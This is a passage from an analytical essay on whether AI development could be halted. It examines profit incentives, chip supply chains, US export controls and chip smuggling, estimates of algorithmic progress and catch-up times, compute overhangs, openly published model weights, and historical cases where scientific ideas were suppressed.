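Public opinion could support or undermine restraint on AI. In 2023 Korzekwa thought the public seemed ready to support concrete limits on AI, and he considers social norms one of the strongest restraints on technology. But hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots. Scientists maintained a taboo on geoengineering when only a handful of them worked on it, whereas AI is a large field in which many people have already invested their careers. Korzekwa also notes that norms against nuclear power have worked tolerably well because two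 plants are only about twice as risky as one. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, equally effective norms would not be enough.

### The money comes before the danger

Profit is the worst factor for anyone hoping to stop AI. Maas, who wants people to take restraint seriously, concedes that several features behind past restraint are weak or absent in AI. Technologies were easier to abandon when they would take a long time to develop, the payoff was uncertain, and developers had nothing profitable to sell along the way. It also helped when a single institution controlled the work or when the public disliked it.

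The nuclear aircraft program had both of the main features that help restraint last. It earned nothing for fifteen years, and the government was its only customer. Time reports that the manufacturers protested loudly when Kennedy cancelled it, but they had no other buyer.

Grace said in her interview that slowing a technology is probably much easier before particular people stand to make piles of money from it next year. AI is already past that point. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Anthropic's passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Revenue isn't profit, and these companies also spend enormous amounts, but the spending gives more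 people a stake in continuing. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) puts the four companies' planned investment 77% above the previous year's. In 2023, Korzekwa estimated annual funding for AI worldwide at around $100 billion, which is far less, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

Grace answers the argument from profit by saying that nobody gains from a machine that kills its maker. People everywhere avoid eating sand without a treaty. She illustrates the point with a game in which two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs one unit. If only one player builds, he takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a chance *p* that the AI destroys everything and both players lose ten units.

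If his rival holds back, a player can expect 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1, or 9 − 20*p*, from building and zero from holding back. If his rival builds, he can expect −1 − 10*p* from building and −10 from holding back. So building is always the better choice when *p* is below 45%, and never is when *p* is above 90%. In between, each player does best by copying the other. Grace works through the case where *p* is 50% and finds that two players who trusted each other could both safely hold back. She stresses that the numbers are invented, but the game shows that whether the players race depends on how dangerous they think AI is.

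Companies sell a long series of products before they reach AGI. A company can believe that the final system would probably be fatal and still think its next model almost certainly won't be, so it has reason to build that model, and the same may be true of the one after. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI, acknowledges this difficulty. It finds no perfect historical analogy for a halt, because earlier cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits, while AI is likely to be extremely useful well before the point where progress has to stop.

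### Do chips make up for it?

Supporters of a halt answer that AI has a chokepoint that gene editing and germ weapons lack. The same institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), says monitoring is feasible largely because making advanced chips is so complex and centralised. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan based on that proposal, in which governments would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and make sure new chips went only there.

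The plan would also let people keep using existing AI systems, because these aren't catastrophically dangerous. That would reduce the problem of profit, since companies could keep selling their current models, although investors who had paid for much better ones would lose a lot of money.

This is a serious advantage, and it makes AI look more like nuclear weapons than like germs. But nuclear history also gives reason to be wary of relying on something that one side controls. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the lesson that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. China could object to a halt enforced through chips for the same reason, since the United States and its allies dominate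 the supply of the most advanced ones.

Chips also differ from uranium because better methods can reduce how many are needed. A more efficient centrifuge makes enrichment cheaper, but a bomb still needs roughly the same amount of uranium. As algorithms improve, a cluster of chips too small to worry inspectors today might, in a few years, be large enough to train a dangerous AI system. Both plans would therefore also restrict research on AI methods, much of which uses no scarce material that inspectors could count.

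## Can progress in computer hardware be stopped on purpose?

Any plan to hold back AI through its chips relies on the difficulty of making them. Each generation is harder to make than the last, so most of the companies that once made leading chips no longer do.

### Why so few companies make advanced chips

A chip factory starts with a disc of silicon. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch the pattern into the surface or fill it with metal. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers. Each new generation has smaller features, so more of them fit on a chip, but making them takes more precise machines and usually more steps. A mistake in any step can ruin the chip. If a chip takes 500 steps, about 61% of the chips will work when each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, but fewer than 1% will work when each step succeeds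 99% of the time.

Chip factories have become very expensive. Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, observed that the cost of chipmaking tools doubled every four years. The factory prices in Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law* rise more slowly, doubling about every seven years. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and he cites an estimate of over $32 billion for one planned for 2028. By 2012, 20 companies could make chips of an old generation, but only five could make the newest ones. Today only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States compete at the leading edge, and TSMC makes almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

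The best lithography machines come from a single company, ASML in the Netherlands. Finer patterns need light with a shorter wavelength, which ASML's machines produce by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines have to guide it through a vacuum with extremely smooth mirrors. Only one supplier, a German company, makes these mirrors. A competitor would have to reproduce the work of both ASML and its suppliers.

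AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

### Gwern's argument

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name loosely for computers getting faster and cheaper. Gwern argues that a government or group of governments could slow this progress by regulating a small number of factories, though he doesn't claim that they should.

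He was mostly thinking about brain emulation, copying a human brain into software. He expected that to need enormous computing power, whereas AGI might need much less. Slower hardware would therefore make AGI more likely to arrive first. Today's AI systems need huge amounts of compute, which makes his argument about factories more relevant to AGI than he expected.

Some of the evidence on whether hardware progress can be stopped comes from accidents. In December 2010, the voltage at a Toshiba memory factory dipped for about 0.07 seconds. The plant took two days to recover, and the world lost 7.5% of that quarter's flash memory. In 2011, floods in Thailand struck a centre that made a quarter of the world's hard drives. Prices roughly doubled, and they didn't return to the old trend when the factories reopened. Backblaze, a data storage company, didn't get back to its pre-flood price per gigabyte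 until September 2013.

These accidents show that hardware production is fragile, but they are weaker evidence that hardware improvement is fragile. Hard-drive makers were also merging into three companies at the time, which probably kept prices high. In 1993, a fire hit a plant that made most of the world's supply of a resin used in chip packaging. The industry identified plenty of alternatives within a week, although a memory shortage lasted another two years.

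Gwern argues more convincingly that a leading chip factory would be much harder to hide than a drug laboratory, because it uses tens of megawatts of electricity and miles of pipes for purified water. Electronics counterfeiters usually avoid this problem by using legitimate factories outside official hours, so enforcing a ban would also require inspectors inside the factories that were allowed to stay open.

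He also notes that governments have subsidized Moore's law for decades and that nobody has seriously tried to stop it. Its long record is therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against determined opposition.

Gwern raises some of the best objections himself. Slower growth would keep people poor, and some would die as a result. He thought China was very unlikely to join an international agreement, because its government depends on economic growth and sees such agreements as tools that other countries use against it. He is also almost certain that no country will bomb a chip factory to delay AGI, since the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union to prevent it from getting nuclear weapons, when the danger was much clearer. He reports that Berglas, who had proposed outlawing faster chips to deprive AI of computing power, later decided that nobody could restrict hardware effectively.

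Some analysts expected rising costs to end Moore's law without any intervention, and one predicted this would happen from 2014. But customers kept paying for better chips, and chipmakers kept building the factories to make them.

### What should a government restrict?

Dath ilan stops new generations of chips. On Earth, this would mean ending research at ASML, TSMC and their competitors while letting existing factories run. This policy would be the most expensive one for ordinary computing, because the same new factories also make processors for phones, laptops and servers. Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law* points out that for 60 years the rest of the industry could safely assume that computers would get faster.

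Stopping new generations of chips also wouldn't stop AI companies from buying more of the current ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. If Google had had only the older designs, it could still have received 65% more chips.

A government could instead limit production of advanced AI chips by setting quotas for TSMC and the memory companies. This would hurt ordinary computing much less and might even help it. An unsigned online guide, The Machine Behind AI's *Chip Design*, reports that server processor prices have risen 10–20% since March 2026, partly because TSMC prioritizes AI chips.

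Controlling who may hold AI chips would burden ordinary users the least, since hardly any of them own one. But total computing capacity would keep growing, and officials would have to track millions of chips that people can resell, move or rent out.

### Can rules single out AI chips?

American export controls on China are the closest real-world test of restricting AI hardware. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. The bureau tightened the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

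BIS identifies AI chips by their "total processing performance", which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the main limit as 4,800. Some chips that score as little as 1,600 also need a licence if their performance is high enough for their area, because otherwise a buyer could combine many small chips to match a restricted one.

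Laptop and phone processors score well below these limits, so a rule can leave most general-purpose chips unrestricted. But the 2023 limits also covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also describes a rule requiring factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can establish otherwise, so makers of other products face paperwork too.

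Chip designers also adapt their products to stay within the rules. The 2022 rule covered only chips that exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. BIS dropped that condition in 2023, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under one of the new limits of 2,400. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by the time Washington required licences for them in April 2025. Regulators can write rules that separate AI chips from ordinary ones, but they have to keep revising those rules.

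### How much did smugglers get through?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be about a third of the country's AI computing power.

Epoch estimates this figure in two ways. The first starts with court cases and news reports, which allege that about 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. Epoch discounts these allegations, because many are unproven and some of the chips may not have reached China, and then adds an allowance for undetected smuggling. This gives about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales, and gives about 700,000. The biggest uncertainty is the allowance for undetected smuggling. Epoch assumes that about a quarter of all smuggling is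 detected, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used a similar method for 2024 alone and estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled that year, though possibly as few as 10,000 (CNAS 2025). Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

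Some of the smuggling methods were simple. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes an American indictment alleging that smugglers loosened serial-number labels with hair dryers and moved them onto dummy servers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. Chinese companies could also avoid smuggling by renting chips in other countries, which was generally legal, and Epoch doesn't count rented chips.

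### Can China make its own?

Chinese companies can design good AI chips but can't make enough of them. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced lithography machines to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore uses an older kind and exposes each layer several times to get finer patterns, which is slower and ruins more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of the advanced machine, which produced the right light but hadn't yet made a working chip.

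SMIC is nevertheless expanding. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that its capacity for advanced chips will grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, enough for millions of AI processors a year. For now, a shortage of memory limits production. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with smuggled and stockpiled foreign memory. It also expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030.

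Critics of the export controls say the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that this worry helped persuade the Trump administration to loosen them. IFP, a think tank that favours strict controls, replies that Chinese companies can't produce AI chips at scale because they can't buy the equipment. Both are probably right, since the controls gave China a stronger reason to become independent, but the restrictions on equipment made that much harder. Restricting machines seems to work better than restricting chips, because a smuggler can carry a chip in a suitcase, while a lithography machine is about the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running.

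### American policy in late 2026

American policy has changed several times. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an upgraded H100, in return for a 25% charge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusing such sales with case-by-case review. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, but announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia gave no reason. Its two newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin, remain barred. However, The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese AI models,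 which suggest that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips.

A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts renting access to advanced chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send these chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. It also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

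The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed if the data centre starts renting them to a restricted company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may have to find out who their customers' customers are. The rule is the closest any government has come to controlling who uses AI chips after they are sold, but it is too new for anyone to know whether it works.

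### Denying a rival is different from stopping together

The export controls are meant to keep the United States ahead, and American companies have kept buying as many of the best chips as they can. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Some of that gap would exist without the controls, because American companies spend far more.

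If everyone stopped together, the United States, which now does most of the enforcing, would have to restrict itself. Export controls cost some American companies sales, but they give the country an advantage over China. A common halt would cost American companies much more without providing that advantage. The US government has struggled to keep even export controls steady for two years.

A worldwide limit on chip production would make some problems easier, though. It would shrink the huge legal supply outside China that smugglers rely on, although scarcer chips would also be more valuable to steal. China would also have less reason to build a separate chip industry if its rivals weren't racing ahead. But it would need some assurance that they had stopped, and it has already begun building one. If it succeeds, a future halt will have to control two supply chains, including one that the United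 States and its allies can't shut down.

### The chips that already exist

Dath ilan slowed progress in computer hardware before anyone had large numbers of AI chips. To get the hardware for AGI, a rule-breaker there would have to build an advanced factory, which is very hard to hide. On Earth, a rule-breaker could use chips that already exist.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. If the total has kept growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, it will be around 50 million by the end of 2026. This extrapolation could easily be wrong by ten million.

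If factories stopped making these chips, the existing ones would eventually wear out. Epoch AI estimates that they typically last three to six years. But sales have grown so fast that, on the same extrapolation, about 60% of the capacity would be less than a year old at the end of 2026. Most of it would still be running three years later. Owners retire chips partly because better ones are available, so they would probably keep them longer if they couldn't buy better ones.

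A government that wanted to remove AI chips would know where to find most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chips smuggled into China would be much harder to find. They made up only about 3% of the world's total, but that was about as much as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time, and whoever kept them could do more with them each year as algorithms improved.

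## How long would limited hardware hold back AGI?

Developers who can't get more chips can look for methods that need fewer. The delay from limited hardware therefore depends on how quickly people improve their methods, and on whether they could keep improving them without increasingly fast computers to experiment on.

### How methods replace chips

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Every adjustment takes computing power, or compute, and developers can usually get a better model by using more of it to train a larger network on more data. They can also get an equally good model with less compute, for example by redesigning the network, removing junk from the data, or choosing a better balance between network size and the amount of data.

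Another method is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, though someone had to train the larger model first.

### How fast do methods improve?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, which measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and newspapers. They started from a known pattern in how a model's error falls as it gets larger:

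error = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that each weight and each piece of data became more useful by a fixed percentage every year, then found the percentages that best fitted the results. They concluded that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), a nearly threefold reduction each year.

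Other estimates are similar. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a halving time of nine months for programs that classify images. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about 4× a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives a higher figure of about 6× a year for the improvement that comes from better methods. The researchers put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then estimated how much capability comes from compute alone by comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since Meta had used the same methods throughout each family. They credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods.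 The three families separately gave estimates of 4×, 5× and 20× a year, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1× to 50×.

The highest of these estimates comes from Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he estimated how quickly the least compute needed to reach a given test score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median across different scores was 16× a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was about 60×. His overall guess is 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, released seven and a half months later, did better with about a tenth of the training compute.

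A few unusual models can enormously change the result of Scher's method. One score level gave 2× a year and another gave 30,000×. A commenter on his full post also pointed out that newer models may be better prepared for the tests, and that many of them use more compute when they answer questions, which training compute doesn't include.

Scher measured how fast followers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. Followers know that the capability is possible, can often copy the methods, and can train on the leader's output. That rate is the right one for someone trying to match an existing system during a halt, but it is probably too fast for someone trying to build the first AGI, who would have nobody to copy.

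Epoch AI's reviewer estimated a rate of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×, and admitted that his answer might change from day to day.

### How long does a shortage of chips last?

Suppose the leading developers stop at today's level while an actor with less compute keeps improving its methods. If the compute needed to reach that level halves every *h* months, an actor with 1/*R* of the leaders' compute catches up after *h* × log₂(*R*) months. An actor with a tenth of their compute needs 3.3 halvings to catch up, and one with a hundredth needs 6.6.

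| Estimate | Halving time | Catch-up with a tenth of the compute | Catch-up with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025: 6× a year | 4.6 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| Epoch AI's guess: 10× a year | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Scher's guess: 20× a year | 2.8 months | 9 months | 18 months |

Cutting a rule-breaker's compute by another factor of ten therefore adds a delay of nine months to just over two years. A government that limits the size of training runs would have to keep lowering the limit at the same rate. *The Closing Window* warns that this approach would probably stop working eventually, for example if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

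### Do small computers benefit as much?

These calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute on a small computer as on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without particular improvements. Together, these reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. With estimates for other improvements included, the factor was still below 100, whereas the earlier work by Ho and colleagues implied a factor of about 22,000 over roughly a decade.

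Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the difference could come from one change in model design. Most language models used the LSTM before 2017, and nearly all have used the transformer since. In the experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and 1/29 to reach a better one. The researchers extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023 and estimated a reduction of about 350×. At the smallest scales, a decade of better algorithms might have cut the compute needed by only 20×, less than the 32× gain from Moore's law.

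If this is right, someone with a small computer will catch up more slowly than the table suggests. But the researchers extrapolated from training runs roughly 100,000 times smaller than those of 2023. They also left out the training developers now give models after the main run, and relied on other people's estimates of the effect of better data.

Better data could matter a great deal. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes a small experiment comparing model designs and data from 2019 with newer ones, in which most of the gain came from the data. A rule-breaker can copy a good dataset onto a few disks. But some of the best data now comes from powerful AI models, so a society that had never built such models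 would have to do without it.

### A supercomputer from the year 2000

Suppose dath ilan had frozen its computers at the level Earth reached in 2000. The fastest machine on Earth at the end of that year, IBM's ASCI White, could do at most 12.3 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or about 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a year of continuous use.

The largest published estimate for an AI training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1.3 million times as much. To close that gap, improved methods would have to halve the compute needed about 20 times. That would take 13.5 years at eight months per halving, or just under eight years if the compute needed fell sixfold each year. The 2024 study's confidence interval gives a range of eight to 24 years.

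Running the machine for longer would hardly help. A ten-year run provides ten times as much compute as a one-year run, which saves 27 months of research at the eight-month rate but takes nine extra years.

Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest a longer delay. They estimate that methods improved by about 2.1× a year for runs that kept growing to the size common in 2023. At that rate, the gap would close in 19 years. If methods improved by only 20× a decade, as they may have on the smallest runs, closing the gap would take 47 years. Runs on ASCI White would fall between those two sizes.

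Dath ilan's restraint has lasted for generations, so on any of these figures slow computers wouldn't have been enough without its suppression of ideas.

The same calculation is relevant to Earth, where a gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 can do more than 80 trillion operations a second, several times as many as ASCI White. If the computation needed kept halving every eight months, then in about 12 years a year of training on one such card would match the largest known training run. But the card's memory is far too small to hold today's largest models, so better methods would have to reduce the size of the model as well as the computation needed to train it.

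These answers are only illustrative, partly because nobody knows how much compute AGI needs. The largest training run so far is a convenient reference point, but AGI might take much less or much more. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations a second, which ASCI White exceeded. His estimate was for running such a mind, and finding the right program could take far more computing power. In the comments on Yudkowsky (2021), *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough with the methods of 2020. On that guess, the compute requirement would have to halve 48 times to come within ASCI White's reach, which would take 32 years at the eight-month rate.

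### Would people have found the methods anyway?

The calculations also assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate on frozen hardware, which nobody has observed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year, so researchers developed their recent methods while compute was growing very quickly.

Chess is a useful comparison because people can still run the old programs. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes tests he commissioned to compare Fritz, the 1995 computer chess champion, with Stockfish 8, a modern program. Modern software could have matched the 1995 champion using about a fiftieth of its compute, and modern hardware could have done so for much less than a thousandth of the cost. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard,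 but software mattered more for reaching the 2015 standard, because adding hardware to the old program could hardly get it there.

Another commenter noted that modern Stockfish beats old programs even on equal hardware, unless the machines are too old to have enough memory to load it. Ho and colleagues cite a study with a similar result for SAT solvers, which are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Solvers from 2019 running on computers from 1999 did about as well as old solvers on new computers.

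So a good program can make old hardware much more useful. But Stockfish's developers test their changes by playing enormous numbers of games on modern computers, so the comparison can't show whether programmers limited to 1995 computers would have found the same improvements.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the same post, thinks hardware drove more AI progress than human effort did. Compute grew by many orders of magnitude, while human work grew by only a few. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments and makes new kinds of methods worth trying. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected that methods would still change if the number of researchers stayed constant, because their discoveries accumulate.

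Some direct evidence supports Shulman's view. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, an idea that looks useless on a small computer might work very well on a large one, and researchers without a large one would have no reason to pursue it.

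*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress in the leading models to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency by only 7.5×. It predicts that frontier progress will slow significantly if compute stops growing. It also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so a rule-breaker without the best developers' private methods might start well behind.

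Researchers may have chosen methods that suit large computers because they had large computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which progress stops once better algorithms have used all the available compute. But it also suggests that under a long shortage, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. Freezing hardware would probably slow the search for better methods, but there is little reason to expect the search to stop.

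### Could a pause make later progress more sudden?

Suppose an agreement limits training runs while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods. When the agreement ends or someone breaks it, developers could use all the new chips and methods at once. People who worry about this call the unused stock an overhang.

If the world's AI computing power kept growing by 2.5× a year, its recent rate based on chip sales, developers could do training runs 16 times as large after a three-year pause. Methods that halved the compute needed every eight months would add a factor of 23. Together, these gains could increase effective compute about 350-fold, with no intermediate systems to learn from. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, lists such overhangs among the ways that restraint could do harm, because society wouldn't have had time to adapt. He still thinks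 people should try hard to be able to slow AI down when safety requires it.

Much of the overhang depends on how governments design the pause. If they also stop AI chip production, the factor of 16 disappears. Even if they don't, companies would have less reason to buy chips that they couldn't use for larger training runs. If finding better methods requires large experiments, researchers would find fewer of them during the pause. When the pause ends, governments could raise the limit in small steps, although a rule-breaker wouldn't obey the limit.

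The outcome also depends on how people use the extra time. A sudden jump is much less dangerous if they solve alignment during the pause, but if they learn nothing useful, they may end up worse off than if they had kept going slowly.

Dath ilan avoids most of the hardware overhang by keeping its chips slow. But it may have a large overhang of ideas, because the researchers in the Basement have been developing theory for generations. If how well a method works depends on the size of the computer, they can't be sure which of their discarded ideas would work on faster machines.

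### Models that anyone can download

Dath ilan could also begin restricting AI before anyone had built powerful models. On Earth, companies including Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have published the weights of some of their models. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers, train it further, or remove its safety restrictions without asking the developer.

Once model weights are published, nobody can retrieve every copy. In early 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA models with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had put the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta could ask websites to take down the links, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already made. Similarly, a government that seized every large data centre would still leave copies on private disks.

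A person who broke a halt could therefore start from a published model, skip the most expensive part of training, and apply methods discovered after the model's release. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual improvements to training after the main run often improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in compute, and that teaching early models to reason at length before answering was equivalent to about a 10-fold increase. The person could also use the published model to produce training data for a new one.

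Rule-breakers would still need hardware. The largest published models need several expensive chips just to run, and training them further takes more chips. If developers publish stronger models before a halt begins, a rule-breaker will have less left to do, and no later agreement can reverse that.

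## Would secrecy, surveillance and expert vetoes keep AGI from being rediscovered?

Slow computers might hold back AGI for years or a few decades, but dath ilan has held it back for generations, so it also has to stop people from having the relevant ideas or acting on them. Its government hides the possibility of AGI, moves the research into a secret project, lets the Keepers bet against proposals they consider dangerous, and watches its citizens electronically.

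### Would somebody else have the same idea?

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. In 1922 the American social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such inventions and discoveries. Their list can't show how common this is, since it leaves out everything that only one person found. But it suggests that silencing one discoverer often won't prevent a discovery.

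How soon others rediscover an idea depends on what they already know. In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, which split more atoms. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), only two people thought of such a reaction in the six years before physicists learned that uranium atoms can split. After that news came out in January 1939, three more thought of it within about a week.

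Other steps were much less obvious. Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it, although the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested the possibility that year. American scientists working on a uranium bomb overlooked the need for fast neutrons for two years, until the British told them. So a society that wants to suppress an idea should try to hide the earlier discovery that makes it obvious.

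The possibility of AGI is hard to keep secret, because the human brain already shows that a physical object can think. The English writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might evolve to replace us as the dominant form of life. In a 1951 lecture, when only a handful of electronic computers existed, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably outstrip people and eventually take control. But neither man knew how to build such a machine, and the methods might stay secret much longer than the possibility.

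Public-key cryptography is a good test, because a government kept the method secret and other people found it anyway. Exchanging coded messages used to require a secret key that both people knew. With public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out in 1970 that this was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ told the public nothing until 1997. But Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, six years after Ellis's work, and three researchers at MIT found essentially Cocks's method in 1977. By the time GCHQ disclosed its work, people had been using the technique for two decades.

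Famous failures of secrecy may make it look less effective than it is. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best, but he also notes that successful suppression might never appear in the public record.

### The physicists who kept quiet

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and wanted to keep it secret from the start. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to classify the patent. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in a few countries. Leading British physicists thought his scheme for a chain reaction wouldn't work and disliked secrecy in science.

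When Szilard heard in 1939 that uranium atoms can split, he approached Enrico Fermi at Columbia University. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history of the episode. Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to warn that he might soon ask for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own uranium experiments and didn't mention secrecy.

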